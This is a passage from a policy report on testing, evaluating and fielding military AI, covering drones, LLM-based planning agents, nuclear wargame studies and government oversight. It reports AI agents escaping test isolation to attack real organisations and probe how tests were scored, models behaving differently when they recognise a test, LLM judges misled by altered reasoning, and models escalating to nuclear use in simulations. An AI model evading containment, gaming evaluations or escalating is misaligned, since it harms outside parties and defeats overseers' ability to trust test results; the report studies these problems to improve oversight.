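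A better design would label each stored item as an observation or an inference and record its source. Testers could then plant a false inference, correct it an hour later and count how many summaries, messages and plans still relied on it. They would also need to measure how long the correction takes, because a three-hour fix is little use if the ships must act within an hour.

### Claims that testing can still support

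Richard and colleagues found no public evidence that could support a broad claim such as "this agent is safe for command". They propose ten narrower claims, which testers could support as testing methods improve.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for a stated role and setting | Trials across the declared conditions, as for self-driving cars | An enemy can create other conditions |
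| Testers can spot a bad plan behind a good answer | Scores for each step in the log | Slow to label, and automated scorers make mistakes |
| Rules block the most dangerous actions | A checker between the model and its tools | A commander's intent is hard to write as a rule |
| Testers can tell real change from normal variation | Repeated runs from the same starting state | A steady average can hide unstable cases |
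| Testers can find what caused a change | Logs, replays and altered memories | A log shows what the agent used, but may not show why it acted |
| Corrections reach everything that relied on an error | Planted errors that testers later correct | Errors may spread faster than corrections |
| Testers can measure how the assembled team differs from its parts | Trials of the whole team in different arrangements | Too many arrangements to test them all |
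| Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Free text has no exact specification |
| Testers can trace a failure through the team | Faults planted at each handover | Well-formed but false content can pass the checks |
| Testers can detect behaviour that appears only in the team | Monitoring of how the agents coordinate | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

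A rule checker is one of the more practical methods. Like the small program that hides the drone's boxes outside the operating limits, it does not depend on the model being right. At the drone's headquarters, it could let the agent draft a search request but block it from sending one without an officer's approval. It would not stop the agent from recommending the wrong village, because the agent is allowed to recommend villages.

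Scoring every step by hand is slow, so developers often use a second language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues review research showing that these judges can be unreliable. In the first benchmark with expert labels, no judge did well on every type of task. Rewording the scoring instructions without changing their meaning also changed the verdicts. In another study, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the rate of false positives by up to 90 per cent. A judge can help people decide which logs to read first, but it should not certify a weapon or command system.

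The study does not assess supervisability, which may be the most important of the four groups for a commander. Measuring whether operators can control an agent takes experiments on people, like those with the drone's operators, and such experiments were outside the study's scope. Counting approvals would not be enough, because approvals rise both when an agent improves and when officers stop checking. The study also leaves open how much a system's behaviour can change before an army should retest or withdraw it.

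### Language models in simulated crises

The most visible tests of language models for military use have been simulated wars. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 two-player games across seven scenarios. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

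At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. All-out nuclear war was rarer than tactical nuclear use; Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice. The main text attributes both GPT-5.2 cases to the accident rule, although some footnotes describe them as the model's choice.

GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its appearances without a deadline and in all of those with one. Payne suggests that safety training may have given it a preference for restraint that gave way when defeat was close. But each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to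 the difference.

The rules also encouraged escalation, because the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The 95 per cent figure appears to include threats of a strategic strike, because they rank above tactical use on the scale. The sample is also small. Claude never reached all-out war in 14 appearances, but even if those were independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 19 per cent.

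*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether language affects a model's decision to recommend a nuclear launch. Nine models advised a state on the last move of a board game in which only that state had nuclear weapons and a launch guaranteed victory. When the state was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and none of the 30 Japanese runs. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs regardless of language.

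In a follow-up, Claude's launch rate on the same English prompt rose from 40 to 93 per cent when it was also told to reason in English, and was 37 per cent when it was told to reason in Japanese. A tester who used only one version of the prompt would have got a precise but misleading result.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, used multiple-choice questions. Researchers from CSIS and Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, two Chinese models had the lowest and highest rates of choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use, with ERNIE at 8 per cent of answers and GLM at 23 per cent. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers.

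All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this variation may come from the test itself, which shuffled the options each time and used a setting that makes answers fairly random. Gemini was the most consistent model on these prompts, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

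The models' answers also varied with the country they were advising. Averaged across models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and the questions have no agreed right answers.

Earlier studies had similar results. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the models tested escalated in wargames between invented countries, often suddenly. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave inconsistent advice when they could answer in their own words. The models in both studies are now out of date, so their escalation and inconsistency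 rates are of little use to a buyer today.

### What a simulated crisis shows about an advisory tool

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 tests, with very different results.

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a state through a crisis lasting many turns | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64 per cent of appearances |
| Touchent | Choose the last move in a game where a launch guarantees victory | Launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the scenario and language |
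| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers |

Part of the gap arises because the researchers counted different units. A model that chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time, independently on each turn, would do so at least once in about a quarter of 16-turn games. That is still far below 64 per cent, so the rules, the wording and settings such as how much the model reasons before it answers must also matter. None of these figures measures GPT-5.2's general tendency to recommend nuclear war.

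The three tests are even weaker evidence about a finished military product. A supplier may add its own instructions, connect the model to classified documents and restrict what it can do. Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system may behave differently from the models they tested and needs its own independent evaluation. A commander also reads the advice before acting on it, and none of the tests included a commander.

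Simulated crises are useful for finding which conditions to vary in a test. An army buying a planning tool could run the finished product through its own exercise scenarios with and without a deadline, in each language its staff use, and with the countries swapped. It could then check whether any of these changes makes the tool drop a peaceful option or move it to the end of the list. This matters because many tools will influence which options a tired officer sees first, though most will never be asked about a nuclear launch.

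### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently in a test than in deployment because it recognises the test. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented place names, unusually tidy files or a dilemma in which every detail matters. Training may have rewarded careful answers to many exam-like problems, so that similar text produces more careful behaviour even if the model is not trying to deceive anyone.

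Invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 0.5 per cent of the tasks it classifies as tests and 5 per cent of those it classifies as real work. If it correctly classifies 80 per cent of test tasks and mistakes 10 per cent of real tasks for tests, testers will measure a violation rate of 1.4 per cent, but the rate in service will be about 4.6 per cent. Running ten times as many tests would make the 1.4 per cent estimate more precise but no closer to the rate in service.

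The crisis simulations are not disguised. Touchent told the models that they were in an academic simulation because several had refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. This is evidence that framing changes a model's answers, but not that models can detect a disguised test.

Testers can reduce the clues that a task is a test by replaying real work from the headquarters with small changes, such as one false report among 50 genuine ones. They can also have people or a separate model sort test tasks from real ones. If the sorters do much better than chance, the agent may also be able to tell the tasks apart. The agent's written reasoning sometimes contains a remark about a test, but the agent may detect a test without such a remark.

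### When a test causes harm

An agent can take actions during a test, and if its isolation fails, those actions can affect the outside world, whereas a failed test of the recogniser only produces a wrong box on a screen. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

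Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. Richard and colleagues see the two companies' disclosures as signs that the testing of advanced AI is still largely improvised.

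A defence ministry could do more damage with the same mistake. If its test network had a forgotten link to the operational network, an agent might send an artillery request that a unit takes as genuine. If a military agent broke into another country's network during a test, that country's government might reasonably treat the intrusion as an attack.

Testers should isolate an agent by technical means rather than rely on instructions to stay inside the test area. They should remove the connections it does not need, give it dummy accounts, and replace real weapons and radios with simulated ones. Before the trial, they can run a harmless program that tries every route out. During the trial, someone outside the system should watch the network traffic and be able to cut the power. These precautions make a test less realistic, which may make it easier for a model to detect that it is being tested.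 For agents that can hack or send orders, the added safety justifies the loss of realism, and testers can recover some realism by replaying real data with no live connections.

### What a tester can do now

The headquarters should begin by limiting the agent's task. "Support the commander" is too broad to test, but "Recommend up to three villages for the next drone flight, using these five sources, for an officer who approves each flight" is narrow enough for testers to sample cases. The agent should have no access to artillery requests, and the rule checker should enforce that limit. If officers start asking the agent where to send patrols, they are using it outside its operating limits.

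The testers should then score the whole sequence of actions. Suppose officers judge the final recommendation sound in 180 of 200 runs. The testers then find in the logs that the agent relied on an out-of-date report in 12 of those 180 runs, tried to open a source outside its list in 7, and invented a sighting that happened to support a sound recommendation in 3. If no run had more than one of these faults, only 158 of the 200 runs, or 79 per cent, were acceptable from start to finish. In the other 22, the agent reached a sound recommendation in a way that could fail next time.

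Each scenario also needs several runs from the same starting memory. An agent that runs ten times on each of 40 scenarios and succeeds in 90 per cent of the runs might always fail on the same four scenarios and always succeed on the other 36. The headquarters could then avoid using it for cases like those four. Or the agent might have a 90 per cent chance of success on every scenario, so that nobody could predict where it would fail. If those failures were independent, it would succeed in all ten runs on only about a third of the scenarios. Testers should therefore report both the average success rate and its spread across scenarios. Extra runs cannot replace extra scenarios, just as more film of the same roadside does little to test the recogniser.

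Finally, the evidence needs an expiry date. The headquarters might accept it for 60 days, or until someone changes the model, its instructions, its tools or its sources. A policy of adopting new models within 30 days of release, as in the United States, could make the evidence expire much sooner.

What an agent stores in memory can make its test results out of date before the retest date, so testers should keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and give it and the version in service the same 200 recorded tasks each week. If repeated runs of the frozen copy always produce between 184 and 192 acceptable results and the version in service produces 170, stored information has probably changed the agent's behaviour. A named officer should have the authority to clear the memory, order new tests or withdraw the agent. If the retest date passes without new tests, the agent should no longer be allowed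 to recommend flights, and the staff should plan them without it.

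## Deciding to field a system, and how armed forces do it now

After the trials, an official has to decide whether units may use the patrol drone, and for what. The official can't decide from the test results alone, because some risk always remains that somebody must accept or refuse. The decision also has to cover what happens when the developers change the software or the army moves the drone somewhere else.

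### Judging the evidence

The evaluator should not work for the programme office, whose staff succeed when the drone enters service. The evaluator still needs the developer's data and the trial logs, and should report directly to the official who decides whether to field the drone, so that the programme office has no chance to soften the findings.

The assurance case brings the findings together, and it can fail even when every part seems to have passed. In the invented figures for the drone, the recogniser met its limit on false marks. But given the share of false marks that operators caught at the normal pace, about 40 false reports a year would still reach headquarters, which would miss 4 of them. That implied four strikes on civilian vehicles a year, when the army was willing to accept about one every two years.

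The evidence therefore doesn't support using the drone to direct artillery. Headquarters would have to let through no more than 1 in 80 false reports to get back to one strike in two years. A second sensor might achieve that, but nobody has shown that it would. To show it with 95 per cent confidence, headquarters would have to be tested on 239 false reports and stop them all. The drone would need about six years of service to produce that many, so testers would have to stage them.

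The same evidence does support the smaller claim that the drone can warn patrols about possible enemy vehicles. If a warning is false, the patrol takes an unnecessary detour. The official could approve that use now and withhold approval for the other until the headquarters trial is done.

An assurance case is only as reliable as the effort someone has put into disproving it. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft with a completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft must be safe because of its long record. They had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open. An evaluator can check for these problems fairly quickly by counting the open hazards and asking who argued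 against the claim that the system was safe.

### Accepting the risk and telling commanders

One named person should sign the decision, because a committee can approve a system without any member feeling responsible for it. American acquisition rules match the signatory's rank to the risk. A programme manager can accept a low risk, but only a service's most senior acquisition official can accept a high one. This works if people know what they are responsible for. Representative Don Bacon complained at a May 2025 hearing that the Pentagon has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

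The signed approval should state the software version, the permitted use, the operating limits, an expiry date and, in words a non-specialist can follow, the remaining risk. For example, "Operators let through 2 in 5 wrong marks in trials" would be much more useful to the next commander than "Residual risk: medium".

Commanders also need error rates for their own district. If a recogniser just meets its requirements, about 9 per cent of the vehicles it marks as military are civilian in a district where 1 vehicle in 100 is military. With the same software, that share rises to about a third in a district where only 1 in 500 is military. A commander there who has only the first figure will trust the software too much.

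### Fielding in stages

The army can limit the harm from anything the trials missed by starting with few users and low stakes.

| Stage | Users | What a report may lead to | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three months | One company | A warning to patrols | Crews keep to the operating limits and record whether each box was right |
| Next six months | One battalion | A second look with another sensor | Audits support the false-mark limit, and staged false reports support the limit for headquarters |
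| After that | The brigade | Artillery, once a second source confirms | Fresh approval every year |

The army has to write these conditions before the first stage begins and be willing to stop, because if each stage leads to the next whatever happens, the stages only delay deployment.

Crews' own records cover the vehicles that the recogniser marked, but a vehicle it missed goes unrecorded unless someone else finds it. Analysts should therefore also watch a random sample of the stored video without the recogniser's boxes. Even then they will sometimes be unsure what a vehicle was, and they should count those cases separately instead of guessing.

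### Triggers for retesting

The army should decide in advance which conditions will require the drone to go back for testing, because a unit that relies on a system will find reasons to keep using it.

| Change | What the testers do |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain the recogniser | Score it on new images from every district in use, replay video through the drone, and repeat the operator trial if its mistakes have changed |
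| New camera, computer or radio link | Repeat the replay, then fly a few live trials |
| New region, season or type of target | Check the data, score the model on new sites, fly live trials and return to the legal reviewer |
| New enemy trick | Have a red team copy it, and see whether crews notice |
| Too many false marks in an audit | Switch the boxes off until they know why |
| One year without any of these | Repeat a small part of the live trials |

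The army has to set a number for "too many". Suppose analysts recheck 1,000 civilian vehicles a week. A recogniser that just meets its limit will produce one false mark in an average week. If the army switches the boxes off whenever analysts find four or more false marks in a week, chance alone will trigger this about once a year. With a threshold of five, that falls to about once in five years, but the army will be slower to notice a real fault. If the true rate rose to 5 in 1,000, a threshold of four would catch it in any given week 73 per cent of the time, and a threshold of five 56 per cent. For the drone, one needless interruption a year seems acceptable in return for noticing faults sooner.

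American policy already requires something like this. Under *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the operational testing manual discussed earlier, a programme manager must write criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. The test plan must include a way to monitor changes in the system and its environment, and testers must support ways to return the system to an earlier version or a safer mode. But the manual sets no thresholds, so a programme manager who wants to avoid retesting can write criteria that will never be met.

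### After a model update and a move

Nine months later, the army wants to use the drone in the neighbouring district, where the recogniser failed its original tests. The developers retrain the recogniser with images from there. Both the software and the place have changed, and testing the new version in the new district would cover only one of the four combinations. The testers therefore score both versions in both districts, with 400 military and 3,000 civilian vehicles in each of the four tests. The figures are again invented.

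| | Home district | New district |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 12 missed, 0 falsely marked | 28 missed, 9 falsely marked |
| New version | 30 missed, 0 falsely marked | 11 missed, 0 falsely marked |

The new version meets both requirements in the new district, but in the home district it misses 7.5 per cent of military vehicles, above the limit of 5 per cent. If the army had tested it only in the new district and then updated every drone, it would have unknowingly made the home district's drones worse.

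The army could keep a different version for each district. Crews might then load the wrong one, so the drone should check its position and show no boxes if the version doesn't match its location. That check is new software and needs its own test at the border between the districts.

The testers also have to test the operators again. If only 1 vehicle in 500 is military in the new district, a third of the marks may be wrong, and operators may respond by checking more carefully or by ignoring the marks. The first operator trial can't show which, because only 1 mark in 20 was wrong in it. The legal reviewer needs to know whether fighters in the new district drive pickup trucks, because if they do, better scores on army lorries would make no difference.

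Much of the earlier work is still valid. The camera, the airframe and the radio haven't changed, so one replay on the drone's own computer is enough to confirm that the new version runs on time.

### American rules, and the offices that apply them

The United States has published more policy on testing and fielding military AI than any other country, but the policy is spread over several documents with gaps between them. The January 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapon systems. It requires realistic testing, and further testing when changes alter how a weapon operates. Senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. An unarmed drone that marks vehicles for an operator falls outside those reviews, and so does most decision-support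 software, even when its recommendations lead to strikes.

The testing manual is broader and applies to AI-enabled systems generally. But the Department of Defense left out generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, until testing procedures for them mature. The 30-day rule in the January 2026 strategy covers new commercial models, which are generative, so the shortest deadline applies to systems the manual has no testing procedure for.

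The same strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are in statute, according to War on the Rocks. The board cannot waive the federal law that stops major weapon programmes from going beyond low-rate production before operational testing is complete, but a subscription to a commercial model will often fall outside that law. Anyone planning a programme should therefore check the latest edition of the directive and the latest annual defence authorisation act, since testing rules are much harder to waive if Congress has written them into law.

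The offices that would check all this have shrunk. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation roughly in half and gave the office seven days to carry it out. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list, War on the Rocks reports. The services' own test agencies still run trials, but with less oversight from outside the services. Programmes dropped from the list also no longer need the director's approval to depart from the testing manual.

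NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, made assurance one of its four pillars and called for standard testing methods and a reserve of outside technical experts. According to an article in War on the Rocks that argues for more testing capacity, the memorandum named no office to do the work and directed no money to it. The memorandum also repeated the demand for new models within a month. The number of companies supplying advanced models for the most highly classified networks had risen from one to eight in May. Each supplier adds another product to evaluate, and each product will change several times a year.

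In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026) obtained a one-page memo of 30 November, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets a target of initial operating capability by October 2027. The command's planners want it to have purchasing powers and were due to discuss them with Congress by the end of December. None of the milestones that Vincent lists concerns testing, but this proves little because a one-page timetable leaves out most things. Still, a headquarters that buys drones, fights with them and answers for how quickly they arrive should not also judge whether they work. Congress could require an outside evaluator when it considers the purchasing powers.

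### What ten Pentagon projects revealed

The best public account of current practice comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon carries out what it calls "Responsible AI". This is a set of principles and six tenets meant to make AI systems safe and trustworthy, and so speed up their adoption. The tenets come from a 2021 memo. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo is not a department instruction but "something that the department has signaled that should be implemented".

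GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the study, lists the ten as the five armed services, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

| Question | Answers from the ten projects |
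|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | Six yes, four no |
| Do any of the project's requirements align with the tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor its outputs after deployment? | Seven yes, three "don't know" |

These answers appear in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) and, in part, in KJZZ's story. The six teams that had identified risks were doing what they should, because every system has some. The four that had found none are more worrying, unless their projects had barely begun. Czyz said that some projects were at an early stage. The four projects that lacked alignment with the tenets did not necessarily break them. Whoever wrote the requirements may have covered range and accuracy, for example, without considering monitoring or governance. That would still matter, because testers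 work from the requirements and rarely test for anything else.

The most useful result for a fielding decision is that three respondents did not know whether monitoring was planned. People running a programme would know if it had a monitoring plan, because such a plan needs money, staff and a data link. The seven who answered yes were describing what they intended to do.

GAO warned that its ten cases can't show how common any of this is. Even if it had chosen them at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. Officials were also reporting on their own projects. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy, so it can't show whether that strategy made things better or worse. It does establish that some American projects got some way into development without these questions being settled.

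GAO's findings about the institutions don't depend on the sample. The division in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials doubted it would fill the rest during a reorganisation. As of April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished. The council where parts of the department exchange information did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times reports that officials from four components had problems during that gap that more collaboration could have helped with. The department agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staffing, but by 22 October it had done neither, a GAO representative told NPR.

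The department also doesn't know exactly how much AI it has. Officials counted 378 uses in February 2026 and thought the true number was probably higher. Without a full list of systems, nobody can confirm that every system passed its tests. Lessons from one purchase may also not reach the people making the next. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* recommended that the department and three other agencies require their officials to collect such lessons systematically, and all four agreed.

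The meaning of "responsible" has also changed. In the 2022 plan, it meant trust built through assessment and oversight. GAO notes that under the January 2026 strategy, Responsible AI is to use models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military use. A government can reasonably refuse to let a company decide how it fights, but if it removes the supplier's limits, it has to rely more on its own testing.

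### Britain, NATO, India and China

Outsiders can read what these governments and NATO say they do, but they can see very little of what happens to a particular system.

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive is binding across the department and requires each part of defence to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. British forces also have decades of experience with safety cases, including a bad experience with the Nimrod. Of the four, Britain probably comes closest to the decision described above. But the public can't read the assurance cases for British military AI, so outsiders can't tell whether they are better than the Nimrod's.

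NATO adopted six principles for responsible use of AI in 2021, including reliability and traceability. Its revised 2024 strategy called for a shared testing and evaluation network. NATO does not approve its members' weapons, so applying the principles is up to each member. NATO also buys some systems for its own headquarters, including a version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. Its announcement highlighted that the process took only six months from requirement to purchase, but gave no test results.

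India's armed forces launched a framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) in October 2024. It sets out five principles (reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy) and criteria for judging systems against them. The criteria make it more useful to testers than a statement of values would be. It is not publicly known whether India has ever held back a system because of the framework.

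China's general rules for testing military equipment took effect in February 2022. Chinese military writers describe three stages: performance tests, operational tests and assessment in service. The last resembles the monitoring that AI needs. Almost nothing is public about how the People's Liberation Army applies the rules to AI. Some evidence comes from *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), for which Sam Bresnick of CSET read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that some of the army's own experts worried about poor data and inadequate testing. These experts may exaggerate problems to win funding, and their articles describe general difficulties, not results for any weapon.

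American practice looks bad partly because the United States lets auditors ask questions and publishes the answers, so this evidence does not show that it is the worst. Rivals can learn about real American weaknesses from the GAO study, but American officials reading Chinese policy learn mostly what China wants known.

### The case for speed

Soldiers may die while a system that would have saved them is still being tested, and these deaths seldom appear in a test report. If patrols in the drone's district lose two soldiers a month in ambushes that the drone would have revealed, six more months of trials would mean 12 deaths. An official who approves a faulty system may face an inquiry, but hardly anyone investigates the deaths that an approved system would have prevented, so officials have a personal reason to delay too long.

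Combat also provides a real enemy, tired crews and unstaged traffic, which a test range can't. By December 2024 OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, had collected about two million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews, its founder told Reuters. No peacetime trial could film that much. Ukrainian crews talk directly to the engineers who make their drones, and may get a fix within weeks. When the enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, a drone that has spent a year in trials arrives with outdated protection. Since July 2025 Ukraine has also invited foreign companies to send their products for trials at the front.

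Hegseth made the general argument for the United States in a January 2026 speech, quoted by KJZZ, in which he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He may be right about some systems. For a unit under attack, a cheap drone that half works is better than none. But a government that hasn't tested a system doesn't know how large the risk from imperfect alignment is, so it can't compare that risk with the risk of delay.

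Administrative approvals cause more delay than testing does, at least in the United States. War on the Rocks lists six to eighteen months to accredit a Pentagon computing facility and most of a year for an engineer's security clearance, besides the twelve to eighteen months for a network authorisation mentioned earlier. The drone's operator trial would take a few weeks. The department's new power to waive rules has not been enough to speed things up. The department missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

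### What combat leaves untested

Learning in combat works best for failures that users can see. A pilot knows at once when a drone loses its video link or flies past a tank, and complains. But if software marks a farm lorry as a target and artillery destroys it, the crew may record a success because nobody inspects the wreck. Two million hours of video contain many such cases with no reliable label. If engineers train the next version on what crews believed they had hit, it will learn the crews' mistakes.

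Rare failures are also hard to learn from. If a system fails dangerously once in 1,000 uses, a unit that uses it 200 times has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing such a failure. A unit that sees none will tell the next unit that the system works. Even a known failure may go unfixed, as Patriot's misclassifications did. Feedback helps only if somebody collects it across units and has the power to act on it.

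Ukraine's experience applies best to similar systems and similar wars. Ukraine is defending its own territory against an invasion, with a long front line from which many civilians have fled, and most of its drones are cheap and carry small warheads. A navy that sends armed autonomous boats into disputed waters in peacetime doesn't have regular combat use to learn from, and its first serious failure could cause an international incident. Armed forces can't learn how to improve a nuclear warning system through repeated use in war at all.

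### Which checks can be shortened

An army can safely shorten a check if units would notice the failure it is meant to catch and could recover from it. It should run the full check where a failure would be hidden or would harm people outside the unit.

| Check | Can the army shorten it? |
|---|---|
| Security approval of a product that another service has approved | Yes, by accepting that approval for the same version and a similar network |
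| Tests of parts that haven't changed | Yes, if a replay gives the same results as before |
| Scores on stored images | Yes, by automating them, though someone still has to collect new images |
| Measuring how often the drone misses vehicles | Partly, by finishing in service while patrols keep their own lookout |
| Operator trial | Partly, with fewer conditions but enough operators |
| False marks on civilian vehicles | Not if a mark can lead to a strike |
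| Fog warning, shutdown and return to an earlier version | No, and these tests are quick anyway |
| Legal review | Only by starting it earlier |

The first row would probably save the most time. Congress has already written into law that one American service should accept another's security approvals, but War on the Rocks describes this as still largely an aspiration.

Armed forces can often field a system for some uses while still testing it for others. The army could give patrols the drone's warnings this month, which would save many of the 12 soldiers, and withhold its reports from the artillery until the headquarters trial is over. The artillery use needs the longer test because an error there could kill a farmer, while an error in a warning would only send a patrol on a detour.

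A 30-day limit can work too, for a new version of a model in a job it already does. The testers would need a secret set of test tasks, a baseline from the old version and a group of operators on call, all arranged before the model comes out, or they won't finish in time. They could run the automated tests in the first few days, replay real work in the following week, hold an operator trial in the third week and use the last week to decide. Thirty days is too short for a new use, such as moving a model from summarising reports to recommending targets, because the tests for that job don't exist yet. In either case, if the evidence isn't ready when the month ends, units should keep using the old version.

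## What states and experts have agreed about testing

Most governments have supported at least one international text on military AI, and several of these texts call for testing before use. None requires states to test, specifies how much testing is enough, or lets outsiders check. Experts from rival countries have agreed on far more technical detail, which was easier because they could not commit their governments.

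### The American declaration of 2023

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including most American allies, but China, Russia and India had not. The United States wrote the first version itself, and all three prefer to discuss the subject in United Nations bodies, where they help write the text.

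Under the declaration, states should subject the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI to "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance within their well-defined uses", and keep testing throughout a system's life. If a system continues to learn in service, they should also monitor it to make sure that critical safety features still work.

The declaration comes closer to a testing norm than any other text that so many governments have endorsed. It covers decision-support software as well as weapons, so it would apply to the patrol drone. Its phrase "well-defined uses" is close to what testers mean by operating limits. But the declaration isn't legally binding, each state decides for itself what is appropriate, and no state has to show its results to the others. The endorsing states have set up a working group on assurance, where they could compare methods.

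The Trump administration does not seem to have withdrawn the American endorsement of the declaration or done much to promote it. It declined to sign the next major text on military AI, in February 2026, and opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons that November.

### From The Hague to A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a "call to action". They did not promise to test, but they recognised that an armed force which adopts AI late may be at a disadvantage, while one that adopts it without enough research, testing and assurance may cause unintended harm. This is the choice in the two-state game, between the loss from being late and the harm from an accident.

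At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action". It commits them to further discussion of measures that include rigorous protocols for test and evaluation. This commitment is more specific than the text from The Hague, but it does not require states to test anything.

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, which again stressed robust testing, along with risk assessment and training. The United States and China declined. The Dutch defence minister said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

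Support fell as the texts became more specific, but this does not show that the wording on testing drove countries away. The American government had changed between the second and third summits, and strained relations between the United States and Europe made some delegations reluctant to sign anything.

### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea voting against. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to military AI systems throughout their life and asked governments for their views, but it did not call on them to test the systems before use.

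A separate series of resolutions deals with autonomous weapons. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, supported a call to negotiate an instrument on these weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) attributes the figure to a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Such resolutions are only recommendations, but they show what most states want, because no single state can block a vote in the Assembly.

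### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The convention dates from 1980 and has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to agree on the elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, later reported that the group had met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. His account is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, one of several automatic transcripts of these talks, which may contain wording errors.

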